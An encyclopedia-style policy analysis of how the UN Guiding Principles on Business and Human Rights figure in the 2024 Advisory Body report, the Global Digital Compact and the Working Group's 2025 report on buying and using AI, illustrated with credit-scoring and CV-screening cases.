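# The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in UN texts on AI governance

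## The Guiding Principles and the UN bodies that apply them to AI

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are 31 principles, each with a commentary, on what states and companies should do about harm that business causes to people's rights. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, drafted them as Special Representative of the UN Secretary-General. The Human Rights Council, the UN's main intergovernmental body for human rights, endorsed them in June 2011. The principles apply to all states and to all companies, whatever their size, sector or location.

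The Guiding Principles bear on AI because companies build most AI systems, and other companies and governments buy those systems and use them on people, but the principles contain nothing specific to AI. Three UN texts on AI governance raise the question of how the principles apply in such cases: "Governing AI for Humanity", a report by an expert advisory body (September 2024); the Global Digital Compact, an agreement among UN member states from the same month; and a 2025 report on buying and using AI by the UN's expert group on business and human rights. UN guidance for companies that build AI followed in 2025 and 2026.

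### Origin and legal status

The Guiding Principles grew out of a failed attempt to bind companies directly. An expert body under the former UN Commission on Human Rights had drafted a set of Norms on Transnational Corporations. The Norms would have given companies the same range of duties under international law that states accept when they ratify human rights treaties. Business associations and human rights groups fought over the draft, few governments supported it, and the Commission declined to act on it. In 2005 it asked the Secretary-General to appoint a Special Representative to begin a new process.

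Ruggie (2011) writes in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, his final report to the Council, that his first mandate lasted only two years and was mainly to "identify and clarify" existing standards. In 2008 he made a single recommendation, that the Council support a three-part framework called "Protect, Respect and Remedy". The Council unanimously welcomed the framework and asked him for practical recommendations on carrying it out. By January 2011 he had held 47 international consultations, and ten companies had tested the due diligence provisions internally.

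Instead of repeating the attempt to create new law, Ruggie said the value of the Guiding Principles lay in "elaborating the implications of existing standards and practices". The official edition, the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), includes a clause saying that they create no new international obligations. This changes little for states, since international human rights law already obliges them to protect people from abuse by others, but it matters a great deal for companies. The commentary describes companies' responsibility as "a global standard of expected conduct" and separates it from legal liability, which national law largely defines. The wording of the principles also reflects this difference, since "must" appears in only two of the 31, principles 1 and 25, and both address states.

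The Council endorsed the Guiding Principles without a vote on 16 June 2011, in resolution 17/4, *Human rights and transnational corporations and other business enterprises* (2011). The endorsement has political weight, but it is not a treaty. In *Business and human rights* (2017), the Council recalled that it had acted by consensus and had established "an authoritative framework". A company that ignores the Guiding Principles therefore falls short of a standard that governments have jointly endorsed, but does not break international law by that alone.

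The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) began applying the Guiding Principles to technology companies before the three AI texts appeared. It launched its B-Tech project for this purpose in 2019, according to UN Today, a magazine for UN staff. At the Council's request, it then wrote a report on technology companies, *The practical application of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2022), which told them to anticipate harm from the way customers use their products.

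### The three parts and the role of the state

The first part, principles 1 to 10, concerns the state duty to protect. This is a duty of conduct, so a state may breach its obligations if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse by companies, but it is not responsible for every abuse they commit. The second part, principles 11 to 24, sets out the corporate responsibility to respect, which covers all internationally recognised human rights and applies even where a government cannot or will not protect them. The third part, principles 25 to 31, concerns access to remedy. The state must ensure that people whose rights a company has harmed can obtain redress, through courts or otherwise, and companies should provide their own channels.

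Two provisions on states recur in debates about AI. Under principle 3, states should enforce laws that require companies to respect human rights and check those laws for gaps. They should also keep company law and similar rules from hindering this respect, give companies guidance, and encourage or "where appropriate" require them to report on their human rights impacts. The commentary calls this "a smart mix of measures", national and international, mandatory and voluntary.

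That phrase leaves governments plenty of room, because principle 3 does not set the proportions of the mix. But a government that relied entirely on voluntary AI guidelines would be hard to defend under the principle, since enforcing law is the first item it lists. In 2022, OHCHR gave examples of both legal requirements and incentives. A growing number of states had passed or were considering laws that would make companies report on their due diligence, while some states tied export credit for technology companies partly to due diligence.

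Under principle 6, states should promote respect for human rights among the companies they do business with. They can do this through procurement and the terms of contracts, according to the commentary. For example, a ministry buying an AI system to detect benefit fraud could demand evidence about wrongful accusations before it signs. But "promote" is a weak verb, and the principle does not oblige the ministry to reject a supplier that refuses.

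### Causing harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it

Principle 13 distinguishes between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship. Under Principles 19 and 22, what a company should do about the harm depends on which of these applies.

| Involvement | Action on the harm | Remediation |
|---|---|---|
| The company causes the harm | Stop or prevent it | Provide it or cooperate in it |
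| The company contributes to the harm | Stop or prevent its own contribution, and use leverage to reduce what remains | Provide it or cooperate in it |
| The harm is directly linked to the company's operations, products or services, without a contribution from the company | Seek to prevent or reduce it, using leverage | Not required, though the company may take a role |

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a developer and rejects a creditworthy applicant because the system gives lower scores to people of her ethnic group. The bank causes the discrimination, since it makes the lending decision. The developer contributes to it if it trained the system on skewed lending records and sold it without testing for bias. If the developer supplied a sound system and the bank added the discriminatory factor against the developer's instructions, the developer is only directly linked to the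 harm through its product.

The applicant's claim on the developer therefore depends on facts that she will seldom be able to see. Two readings of the text make it harder for the developer to deny responsibility for the result. The commentary to principle 13 includes omissions among a company's activities, which would cover a failure to test. OHCHR treats design, development, marketing, sale, licensing and deployment as a technology company's "own activities", so the developer cannot blame a design flaw simply on the customer's misuse.

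Neither principle 13 nor its commentary specifies how large a part a company must play before its link to a harm becomes a contribution. That distinction determines whether the company should help put the harm right. The gap is a practical problem for AI because the path from training data to a decision about a person may run through several firms. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), observed that complex AI value chains make it unclear who is responsible.

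Under principle 14 every company has the same responsibility, but the means of meeting it may vary with the company's size and the severity of its impacts. Under the commentary, severity depends on scale (roughly, how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches) and irremediable character (whether anyone can undo it). Small companies may run simpler processes unless their impacts are severe, so a ten-person firm whose scoring system serves forty banks could not use its size to justify doing less.

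### Human rights due diligence and leverage

Human rights due diligence is the process by which a company finds out about its impacts and deals with them. Ordinary risk management asks what could hurt the company. Due diligence under principle 17 has to cover risks to the people affected, and it should begin early, since the terms of a contract can already raise or lower those risks. It has four steps:

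1. Assess actual and potential impacts (principle 18). The company draws on human rights expertise and consults the people it may affect, before a new activity or a product launch and at intervals afterwards.
2. Act on the findings (principle 19). Someone at the right level has responsibility for the problem, and budgets and oversight allow a real response.
3. Track whether the response works (principle 20), with suitable indicators and with feedback from inside and outside the company, including from affected people.
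4. Communicate the results (principle 21). Outsiders should receive enough information to judge whether the response was adequate, and companies whose operations carry risks of severe harm should report formally.

In the first step, the bank would ask which applicants the system might wrongly turn down before buying it, and would talk to people from those groups. An average accuracy figure from the vendor would not be enough, because it can hide a high error rate for a minority. Once the system was running, the bank would track its effects by comparing outcomes between groups. The fourth step might be limited, because principle 21 also protects "legitimate requirements of commercial confidentiality". A developer could cite this to withhold details of its model, and the principle gives no rule for weighing confidentiality against the outsider's need to judge the response.

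If a company's value chain is so long that examining every firm in it would be unreasonably difficult, the commentary to principle 17 allows the company to identify the areas of greatest risk and start there. Due diligence may help a company answer a legal claim, but companies should not assume that it fully absolves them of liability.

The second step involves leverage, which is a company's ability to change the wrongful practices of another party that causes harm. The developer in the credit case may have some leverage over the bank, for example through licence terms, training for the bank's staff or control over updates. Under the commentary to principle 19, a company linked to a harm it has not contributed to should use any leverage it has. If it has none, it should look for ways to gain some, such as incentives or joint action with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the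 relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do.

The sequence is hardest to follow when the relationship is "crucial", meaning that the other party provides something essential that the company cannot reasonably get elsewhere. A deployer that depends on one AI supplier could be in that position. The commentary allows such a company time before it decides whether to leave, but less time the more severe the abuse. A company that stays should be able to show its continuing efforts to reduce the harm and be ready to accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences.

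### Remediation and complaints to companies

Due diligence mainly concerns future harm. Under principle 22, a company that finds it has already caused or contributed to harm should provide remediation or cooperate in it. The rejected applicant, and others whom the system wrongly marked down, might need a fresh decision, compensation or an apology.

Principle 29 adds that companies should set up or join complaint channels, called operational-level grievance mechanisms, for people they may harm. These channels help companies identify problems early as part of due diligence and give people a way to seek redress. People can use them without alleging a human rights abuse, and companies may not use them to keep anyone from going to court.

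To be effective under Principle 31, a complaint channel should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent and compatible with human rights, and the company should learn from the complaints. Company-level channels should also be based on dialogue with the people meant to use them. Accessibility and equity are demanding criteria when applied to AI. An applicant who does not know that software scored her has little reason to look for a complaint channel, and if she finds one, she needs enough information about the score to dispute it. The commentary notes more generally that people with a grievance often have far less information and expert help than the company.

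### Who wrote the three AI texts

The three AI texts come from UN bodies with very different kinds of authority. The Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence wrote "Governing AI for Humanity". According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, it had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations and convened for twelve months from 26 October 2023. They came from governments, companies, civil society and academia, but served in a personal capacity.

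*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, opens by stating that it represents "a majority consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. It does not commit the members' employers either. The Advisory Body's terms of reference required it to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives" in AI governance. It could only make recommendations, which governments would then have to take up.

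Heads of state adopted the Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024, according to a slide deck by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI that has the same title as the body's report. The Compact is a political commitment, not a treaty, but member states can still hold one another to its language because they all accepted it. They cannot do this with the opinions of the Advisory Body's 39 individual members. Companies were not parties to the decision, so what the Compact asks of them is an expectation from states.

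The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights has the closest tie to the Guiding Principles. The UN Human Rights Council created it in the same resolution that endorsed them, and appoints its five independent experts. They promote the Guiding Principles, recommend good practice, advise on national legislation on request, visit countries and report every year to the Council and the General Assembly. Explaining how principle 6 or principle 13 applies to an AI purchase is part of the job that states gave the Working Group. Its 2025 report draws on more than 75 written submissions, as well as interviews and consultations, and covers only states and businesses that buy or use AI without developing it. The Working Group's interpretation carries expert weight, but the resolution gives it no power to order a company to change a system or pay compensation.

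## September 2024: the Advisory Body's report and the Global Digital Compact

The Advisory Body released "Governing AI for Humanity" on 19 September 2024, according to the UN press release *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). Member states adopted the Global Digital Compact three days later as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Advisory Body mentions the Guiding Principles as an example of UN experience with companies. The states go further in the Compact and call on companies to apply the Principles.

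### One reference in "Governing AI for Humanity"

In paragraph 79 of its report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI writes that engaging with the private sector will be important for "meaningful accountability and remedy for harm", and that the UN has experience of this through the Guiding Principles. This is the only reference to the Guiding Principles in the main text. The Advisory Body does not ask companies to carry out human rights due diligence or governments to require it, and it does not explain what the UN has learned from thirteen years of promoting the Guiding Principles.

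The Advisory Body also drew up five principles for new AI institutions, whose similar name makes them easy to confuse with the Guiding Principles. The fifth would base AI governance on the UN Charter, international human rights law and other agreed commitments. It received the strongest support of the five during consultations, from governments and companies as well as civil society. But agreeing that human rights law should be the foundation doesn't settle what a company has to do, which the Guiding Principles address.

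The Guiding Principles are also missing from the report's surveys of existing norms. One chart lists selected documents from the UN and related organisations that bear on AI. Its human rights group contains UN treaties, labour conventions and a labour code of practice on workers' personal data, but not the Guiding Principles. Their lack of legal force cannot explain the omission, because the chart marks only some of its entries as binding. A long note on norms that could support a UN policy dialogue also omits them, although it includes non-binding texts such as UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The chart is explicitly not exhaustive, so the omission may be an oversight. A government official using these lists to identify the UN standards that apply to an AI company would still not find the Guiding Principles, which are the main one.

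None of the seven recommendations would create a due diligence duty. The Advisory Body proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building skills, a global fund, a framework for training data and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. Some could help indirectly. For example, the data framework would set common standards on where training data comes from, for "rights-based accountability", and a developer would need this information to assess its impacts. However, the Advisory Body expected the framework to produce model contracts and technical arrangements, and wrote that the results need not be binding law.

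Tougher proposals appear in the report's boxes, several of which summarise expert discussions. One is mandatory child impact assessments of AI systems. Another is binding commitments alongside companies' voluntary promises to label deepfakes, which the report describes as important first steps that do not sufficiently reduce the risks to society. A third is "binding norms and measurable standards" for those who develop and design AI products. These proposals come closer to mandatory due diligence than paragraph 79 does, but the Advisory Body did not include them in its recommendations.

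The Advisory Body gave two reasons for avoiding stronger institutions. Respondents to its interim report said that monitoring and enforcement would first need treaty obligations, and that the case for such functions "was not yet made". Member states also had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Some of those consulted, however, had asked for a body with "muscle and teeth". The Advisory Body left open the possibility of stronger institutions if the risks became more serious, and included remedies for harm among the things that a future AI agency might coordinate.

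These reasons explain the absence of an international enforcement agency better than they explain the omission of due diligence. The Advisory Body could have recommended that governments require due diligence from AI developers without proposing a new agency, because national regulators and courts could enforce the requirement. It also supplied an argument for such a requirement when it observed that leading AI companies often have more direct influence ("leverage" in the terms of the Guiding Principles) over later uses of their systems than most countries acting alone.

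### What states promise and what they ask of companies

The final text of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* is more specific. In its clauses on human rights and companies, states mainly use "we commit" to make political promises about their own conduct and "we call on" to make requests to companies, which have not made any promises themselves.

| Paragraph | Wording | Addressee | Content |
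|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | "Call on" | The private sector | Apply the Guiding Principles |
| 23(b) | "Commit" | States themselves | Set up safeguards against human rights harm, including through due diligence, oversight and remedy mechanisms |
| 25(a) | "Call on" | Digital technology companies and developers | Respect human rights, including through due diligence and impact assessments throughout the technology's life cycle |
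| 25(b) | "Call on" | The same companies, and social media platforms | Respect human rights online, prevent and mitigate abuses, and provide remedy in line with the Guiding Principles |
| 32(b) | "Call on" | Digital technology companies and developers | Develop accountability frameworks for the industry, with auditable public reports |
| 36(c) | "Call on" | Digital technology companies and developers | Counter harm from AI-enabled content, including through safeguards in model training |

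Paragraph 22 has the widest reach because it is addressed to the whole private sector, including both the developer that sells a credit-scoring system and the bank that buys it. Paragraph 25 is narrower because it is addressed to digital technology companies, a group that does not normally include banks. Its request for remedy, in paragraph 25(b), also concerns human rights "online", a word that fits poorly with a loan refused at a branch. A rejected applicant would therefore do better to rely on paragraph 22, which covers the Guiding Principles as a whole, including those on remediation.

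Another sentence in paragraph 22 has a similar problem. In it, States promise to uphold human rights law throughout the life cycle of technologies so that "users" can benefit safely and are protected from abuse. The bank uses the scoring system on the applicant, so she is not a user. Paragraph 23(b) avoids this problem by referring to individuals.

Paragraph 23(b) is the most important of these clauses for governments because it sets out what they themselves commit to do. It does not specify who should carry out the due diligence. It could mean that a ministry must examine the human rights impacts of the technology it uses, such as a system for detecting benefit fraud, or that the government must make companies carry out due diligence. A state could claim to have kept its commitment by doing either. States have less discretion over oversight and remedy, since they commit to establishing "effective"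 mechanisms for them.

The other two requests add some detail to the Guiding Principles. Paragraph 32(b) calls for auditable reports, which goes a little further than the reporting expected under principle 21. But it doesn't specify who would audit them, and it leaves companies to develop the framework themselves, in consultation with governments and others. Paragraph 36(c) is the only one of the six clauses that mentions AI model training. It concerns harmful content, such as hate speech, so it would not cover the skewed lending records in the credit-scoring case.

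### How the clauses reach AI

All six clauses belong to Objective 3 of the Compact, which covers human rights and safety in the digital space. Objective 5 (paragraphs 50 to 63), which covers AI governance, does not mention the Guiding Principles. In it, States refer to international human rights law and UNESCO's Recommendation and ask standards organisations to develop AI standards that uphold human rights, but they do not ask AI companies to carry out due diligence.

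The clauses in Objective 3 still apply to AI, for two reasons. First, paragraphs 22 and 23 concern emerging technologies, which paragraph 8(i) defines as including AI. The definition also describes the life cycle of these technologies as running from the stage before design through testing, sale and procurement to decommissioning. Second, under paragraph 8(c), states must respect, protect and promote all human rights online and offline. The principles in paragraph 8 apply across the whole Compact, so Objective 5 cannot sensibly be read as an exception. The text would contradict an AI company's argument that the call to apply the Guiding Principles was meant only for social media platforms.

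The separation could matter more for follow-up. Objective 5 began the process of creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, but it contains no instruction for either to examine companies' due diligence. The Compact's zero draft, from April 2024, would have had the dialogue promote AI safety standards compatible with human rights law, but that wording was gone by the second revision in June.

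Paragraph 4 limits the whole Compact to "the non-military domain". The second revision had applied this limit only to particular subjects, such as AI systems and cybersecurity. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to a police force and an army, the Compact's requests cover only the sale to the police. The Guiding Principles have no such exception, so the company has the same responsibility to respect human rights in both sales.

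### From the zero draft to the final text

Between April and June, negotiators changed all the main clauses on companies. The wording in the second revision remained largely unchanged in the final text.

| Subject | Zero draft (April) | Revision 1 (May) | Revision 2 (June) and final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding Principles and the private sector | States recognise the responsibilities outlined in them | States call on companies to uphold them | States call on companies to apply them |
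| States' own safeguards | No mention of due diligence | Adds "conducting" due diligence | Due diligence, plus oversight and remedy mechanisms |
| Due diligence by technology companies | Incorporate human rights law, with assessments specific to children's rights | Respect and apply human rights law; children's assessments gone | Respect human rights; "law" gone |
| Abuses and remedy | Promote, protect and respect rights; be accountable for violations and abuses | Comply with and respect rights; prevent abuses | Respect rights; mitigate and prevent abuses |
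| AI-generated content | Identify and authenticate it | Much the same | Adds safeguards in model training |

The largest gain for the Guiding Principles came in May with the first revision, in which states asked companies to act on their responsibilities. In the zero draft, states had only recognised that companies have these responsibilities. The later change from "uphold" to "apply" probably makes little difference, although a company can more easily claim to uphold a standard without changing its procedures.

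The states' commitments also expanded with each revision. The second revision added oversight and remedy, which correspond to the third part of the Guiding Principles. It also removed the word "conducting" before "due diligence", which made it unclear who should carry out the due diligence.

The requests to technology companies became somewhat weaker. Dropping the assessments specific to children's rights is a real reduction, because the Guiding Principles mention children only as one of several groups that may need particular attention. Removing "law" from paragraph 25(a) is harder to judge, because it weakens the language but also brings the text closer to the Guiding Principles, which do not treat companies as directly bound by human rights treaties. Changing "promote, protect and respect" to "respect" also fits the Guiding Principles, which leave protection to states.

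In the May text, states called on companies to increase transparency around their systems and, separately, to develop accountability frameworks. Negotiators kept the goal of greater transparency, but from June the frameworks were meant to achieve it. A company could therefore wait for an industry framework before disclosing more, whereas under the May text it would have been asked to start on its own.

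The plans for expert help also shrank. The zero draft asked the Secretary-General to propose a UN Digital Human Rights Advisory Service to give governments and companies practical guidance on request. The first revision supported the idea but left it to voluntary funding. By the second revision, states merely took note of the UN human rights office's efforts, including such a service "within existing resources". This matters especially for smaller AI developers, which are less likely to employ anyone who can assess human rights impacts.

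The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, reports in *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) that more than ten states broke the silence procedure on the Compact in the final weeks. Under this procedure, a draft counts as agreed if nobody objects by a deadline. The foundation also reports that Russia submitted a last-minute amendment to the Pact for the Future. States still adopted both texts.

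### Objections from civil society

Some groups wanted the Compact to rule out certain uses of AI. In March 2024, the General Assembly had called on states to refrain from or cease using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024), from the human rights and digital policy organisation Global Partners Digital, recommended that the Compact build on this by naming such systems. Its two examples were social scoring and systems that use biometrics to identify or categorise people or infer their emotions. Neither the next two revisions nor the final text included such a list.

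The call to apply the Guiding Principles does not fill that gap, because the Principles do not prohibit any technology in advance, though they may lead a company to withdraw a harmful product. A developer of emotion-recognition software could assess the risks, conclude that they were manageable and continue selling it. Global Partners Digital's proposal would have given states and the public a fixed basis for disputing that conclusion.

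The Friedrich Naumann Foundation says the final text of the Compact had become increasingly vague over successive revisions, and reports that civil society groups criticised the weak place of human rights law in its core commitments. One complaint was that the Compact did not explicitly require mass surveillance by states to meet the tests of legality, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality. The drafts did become vaguer on surveillance. The zero draft required laws on surveillance and encryption to be consistent with standards on privacy, freedom of expression, due process and effective recourse, while the text a month later required only that they comply with international law.

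The Guiding Principles apply to a company that sells surveillance software, but they provide little guidance on surveillance by the government, because the state duty to protect mainly concerns abuse by companies and other third parties. People have to rely on human rights treaties for protection from abuse by the government itself, and the critics wanted the Compact to spell out what those treaties require.

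### Voluntary standards as an answer to voluntarism

The Advisory Body complained in paragraph 41 of its report that accountability and remedies for harm from AI are mostly absent, and that "Compliance rests on voluntarism." Yet the one instrument it cited on companies' accountability is itself non-binding. The Compact has the same tension, since states promise effective remedy mechanisms but can only ask companies to provide remedy themselves.

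Endorsing the Compact is also voluntary. In paragraph 66, states invite companies and other organisations to endorse the Compact and help carry it out, and ask the Secretary-General to publish information on endorsements from December 2024. The zero draft would have invited participants to report their progress every year through an online portal. The first revision changed this to voluntary national reporting, and the second dropped the invitation. An endorsement records a company's support but does not commit the company to showing what it has done. The call to apply the Guiding Principles also covers companies that do not endorse the Compact.

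A reasonable reply to the charge of inconsistency is that the Guiding Principles, besides setting voluntary standards for companies, tell states to enforce laws that make companies respect human rights, as part of a mix of mandatory and voluntary measures. On this view, the two texts invoke that instruction when they invoke the Principles. They rely on a non-binding document that itself calls for binding law, and national parliaments are the right place to make it.

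This reply only weakly defends the Advisory Body. Paragraph 79 presents the Guiding Principles as experience in engaging the private sector and leaves out the state duty to protect human rights. The Advisory Body expected much of the work on accountability to happen at national and regional level, but did not recommend what national laws should require of AI companies.

The argument works better for the Compact, but only because states promise effective oversight and remedy in paragraph 23(b). A government could hardly provide these without legal powers to investigate companies and order redress, whether under new or existing laws. Paragraph 22 does not support the argument because it calls on the private sector, but not governments, to apply the Guiding Principles. Paragraph 23(a) does not support it either. States promise there that their laws on digital technology will comply with international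 law, which restricts the laws they pass but does not oblige them to pass one on due diligence.

The lack of any check on compliance may also be a bigger problem than the lack of legal force. The Advisory Body pointed to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money-laundering without a treaty. Its members review one another, and countries and companies that fall short suffer damage to their reputation. Neither the Advisory Body nor the states proposed anything similar for the Guiding Principles. A government that wants a due diligence law for AI can cite paragraph 23(b) in support. But the Compact gives nobody the power to rule on whether a country's arrangements are effective, so a government that prefers a voluntary code can say that its existing ones are.

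## 2025: the Working Group's report on buying and using AI

In its report A/HRC/59/53 of 14 May 2025, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights addressed what a ministry or a bank should do when it buys an AI system, which the Compact's call to apply the Guiding Principles does not specify. Lyra Jakulevičienė, who chaired the Working Group, presented the report to the Human Rights Council on 19 June.

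States, companies, civil society groups and academics sent written submissions for the report, and the Working Group also met trade unions. Some of the report's examples of good company practice come from third parties. For example, a legal consultancy described Accenture's complaint procedure for AI, and a foundation described how IBM involved stakeholders in testing its hiring tools. The Working Group gives no figures on how well either worked, so the examples show what a company can do but are weak evidence that it helps.

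The report covers only buyers and users of AI. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2024) called the companies among them "non-tech businesses" in the notice for a November 2024 consultation. The report focuses on "narrow AI", meaning systems that perform specific tasks or work within a set domain, such as software that ranks job applications. The Working Group noted that human rights responsibilities apply at every stage of an AI system's life, including development, but did not examine development directly.

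### What states should do as regulators, buyers and users

The Working Group addresses 15 recommendations to states in paragraph 65. Five of them are especially demanding:

- Prohibit the deployment of AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights standards.
- Carry out human rights due diligence throughout the life cycle of AI systems, and require it of others.
- Make public registration mandatory for AI systems that public and private bodies deploy.
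- Create ways to notify people before a system goes into use and when it affects their rights.
- Shift the burden of proof for AI-related harm to businesses and public authorities.

Principle 3 of the Guiding Principles lets each government choose its mix of mandatory and voluntary measures. These recommendations narrow that choice, because a government could hardly follow them without passing laws on due diligence, registration and evidence in court.

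Some laws of this kind already exist, and the Working Group cites New York City's, which requires independent bias audits for AI systems that inform employment decisions. It is more critical of the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty in the field. The convention applies to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, but each signatory decides how far its measures cover other companies, so a bank that scores loan applicants could fall outside it.

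As buyers, governments can look for human rights problems before a system harms anyone. In its standard tender language, Chile asks AI suppliers for statistical measures of fairness, additional data protection and an analysis of bias. But procurement officials often know less about AI than suppliers do and have little time to question their claims.

Governments also use AI on people who cannot easily go elsewhere, such as benefit claimants, who usually have only one welfare office. The Working Group's main example is the Dutch System Risk Indication, or SyRI, which the government used to detect fraud involving benefits, allowances and taxes. In February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and found the use of SyRI insufficiently transparent and verifiable, according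 to the summary on the Dutch judiciary's website, Rechtspraak's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). In *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021) call the ruling one of the first to use Article 8 to stop a welfare authority's automated decision-making system.

SyRI supports the Working Group's point that governments tend to examine harm only afterwards, but it is a poor example of procurement. The Dutch social affairs ministry developed the system itself, according to the Asser Institute's *Curtailing the surveillance state* (2020), so asking a supplier better questions would not have solved the problem. The court also relied on the state's own obligations under a human rights treaty, which do not depend on the Guiding Principles.

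### The Dutch impact assessment is not mandatory

The Working Group reports that the Netherlands responded to SyRI with a public register of algorithms and a Fundamental Rights and Algorithm Impact Assessment. It makes two errors about the assessment, describing it as compulsory whenever an algorithm helps with decisions and as binding on companies as well as public bodies.

The Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022) describes itself as a discussion and decision-making tool for government organisations. In December 2025, seven months after the Working Group's report, the ministry's state secretary told the Dutch senate that the ministry "recommends" it. The letter, *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (2025), adds that officials were still exploring whether to make a human rights assessment more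 binding for certain algorithms. Central government had agreed in 2022 to examine the human rights impact of new high-risk AI systems, but organisations could use this assessment or a comparable one. The agreement did not cover private companies.

The error may come from a non-binding motion that the Dutch parliament adopted on 5 April 2022. According to ECNL's *Netherlands sets precedent for human rights safeguards in use of AI*, the motion called on the government to make the assessment mandatory before using algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them.

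Even a legal duty might not produce good assessments. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) examined ten completed assessments for the interior ministry. Four gave full and reasoned answers to most questions, while the other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers. The sample was small, and the five organisations that supplied it had volunteered, so the average quality elsewhere could well be lower. All the organisations said the exercise had started an ethical discussion, but many answers reflected the organisation's perspective, whereas due diligence requires the perspective of the citizens whom the algorithm might affect.

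### What businesses should do

The Working Group makes 12 recommendations to businesses in paragraph 66. A company should commit to human rights at the highest level, then identify the AI systems it uses. The Working Group found that states and businesses had little awareness of their own AI use. The company should then carry out due diligence on each system, repeat it over time and involve the people at risk. H&M, for example, runs its AI projects through a checklist and reviews the products regularly after deployment.

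A company that invites tenders should require suppliers to follow human rights standards, conduct their own due diligence and report possible harm. Its board should oversee human rights issues, particularly in high-risk areas such as healthcare and human resources. People who deal with the AI system should be given an explanation they can understand, be asked for consent before it is deployed and have access to a complaint channel.

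The Working Group also wants businesses to accept responsibility for the tools they deploy. It cites Spain's national football league, which was fined over the alleged lack of a data protection assessment before biometric identification systems were installed in stadiums. The league disputed the fine, arguing that it was not responsible for processing the biometric data.

In paragraph 46, its most ambitious request to buyers, the Working Group says they should ask for a list of the software's components or for documentation that helps explain its results. It adds that algorithmic transparency should take precedence over trade secrets, especially where the risk to human rights is high. Principle 21 protects legitimate commercial confidentiality but does not specify how to weigh it against disclosure. The Working Group gives transparency priority, but only a law or a contract can make a supplier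 comply. Because the request concerns procurement, the information would go to the buyer first, and anyone the system had harmed would benefit only if the buyer passed it on.

### Red lines

The Working Group considers no safeguard sufficient for some uses of AI. In paragraph 64, it calls on the international community to agree urgently on "red lines", or prohibited uses, and names remote real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring.

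This overlaps only partly with the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the prediction of individual criminal offences. The ban on real-time biometric identification covers only law enforcement use in publicly accessible spaces, and the list does not include mass surveillance as such.

The Working Group overstates its case when it writes that current legislation "does not set absolute limits". Eight of the EU's nine bans had applied since February 2025, and the Working Group mentions them elsewhere in the report. Its narrower criticisms are stronger. The AI Act lets companies export systems they may not sell in the EU, and it has broad exceptions for some high-risk sectors.

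### An example: a tool that screens CVs

Suppose an employer buys a tool that ranks CVs. The vendor built it on another company's general-purpose language model. The tool gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment, and the employer rejects a woman who spent three years caring for a parent. The Working Group's recommendations would apply roughly as follows.

| | Before the tool is in use | After the rejection |
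|---|---|---|
| Employer | Lists the tool in its inventory, asks which applicants it may wrongly exclude, consults workers and unions, and puts testing and documentation into the contract | Has a person review the decision, corrects the harm, compares results between groups and presses the vendor to fix the tool |
| State | Requires due diligence and public registration, and provides independent oversight | Provides a court or regulator with adequate powers and puts the burden of proof on the employer |
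| Applicant | Receives notice, an explanation she can understand and a request for consent | Learns that the tool affected the decision, and can complain or go to court without first having to prove how the model works |

The table omits the developer of the language model because the recommendations reach it mainly through the employer. The employer can ask the vendor how the model treats career gaps, and the vendor can ask the developer. Each request depends on a separate contract, and the developer may never have heard of the employer. States can reach the developer more directly. The Working Group recommends that they require due diligence throughout the life cycle of AI systems and clear documentation of the systems' capabilities, limitations and data sources. But these two recommendations do not specify what a developer should test or change.

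It is also unclear whether the developer would carry the burden of proof. The written recommendation refers to "businesses and public authorities", but at the Council session Jakulevičienė spoke of shifting the burden to "AI providers", according to *Interactive Dialogue with the Working Group on the Issue of Human Rights* (2025), a summary of the session by the Geneva human rights centre GCHRAGD. The written version is better for the applicant, who knows which employer rejected her but probably not whose model it used.

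### Delays to the EU AI Act

The Working Group presented the EU AI Act as a leading example of the shift from voluntary guidelines to binding law. The Act classes CV-sorting software as high-risk, and its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). One reason was that the technical standards were late. The first standard for high-risk systems came out only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

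The rejected applicant therefore cannot yet rely on these rules, although data protection and equality laws may help her. The postponement also covers the fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Working Group cited as a duty of some deployers. Blijden and colleagues explain that this duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services. It does not cover ordinary private employers, so it would rarely help an applicant like her.

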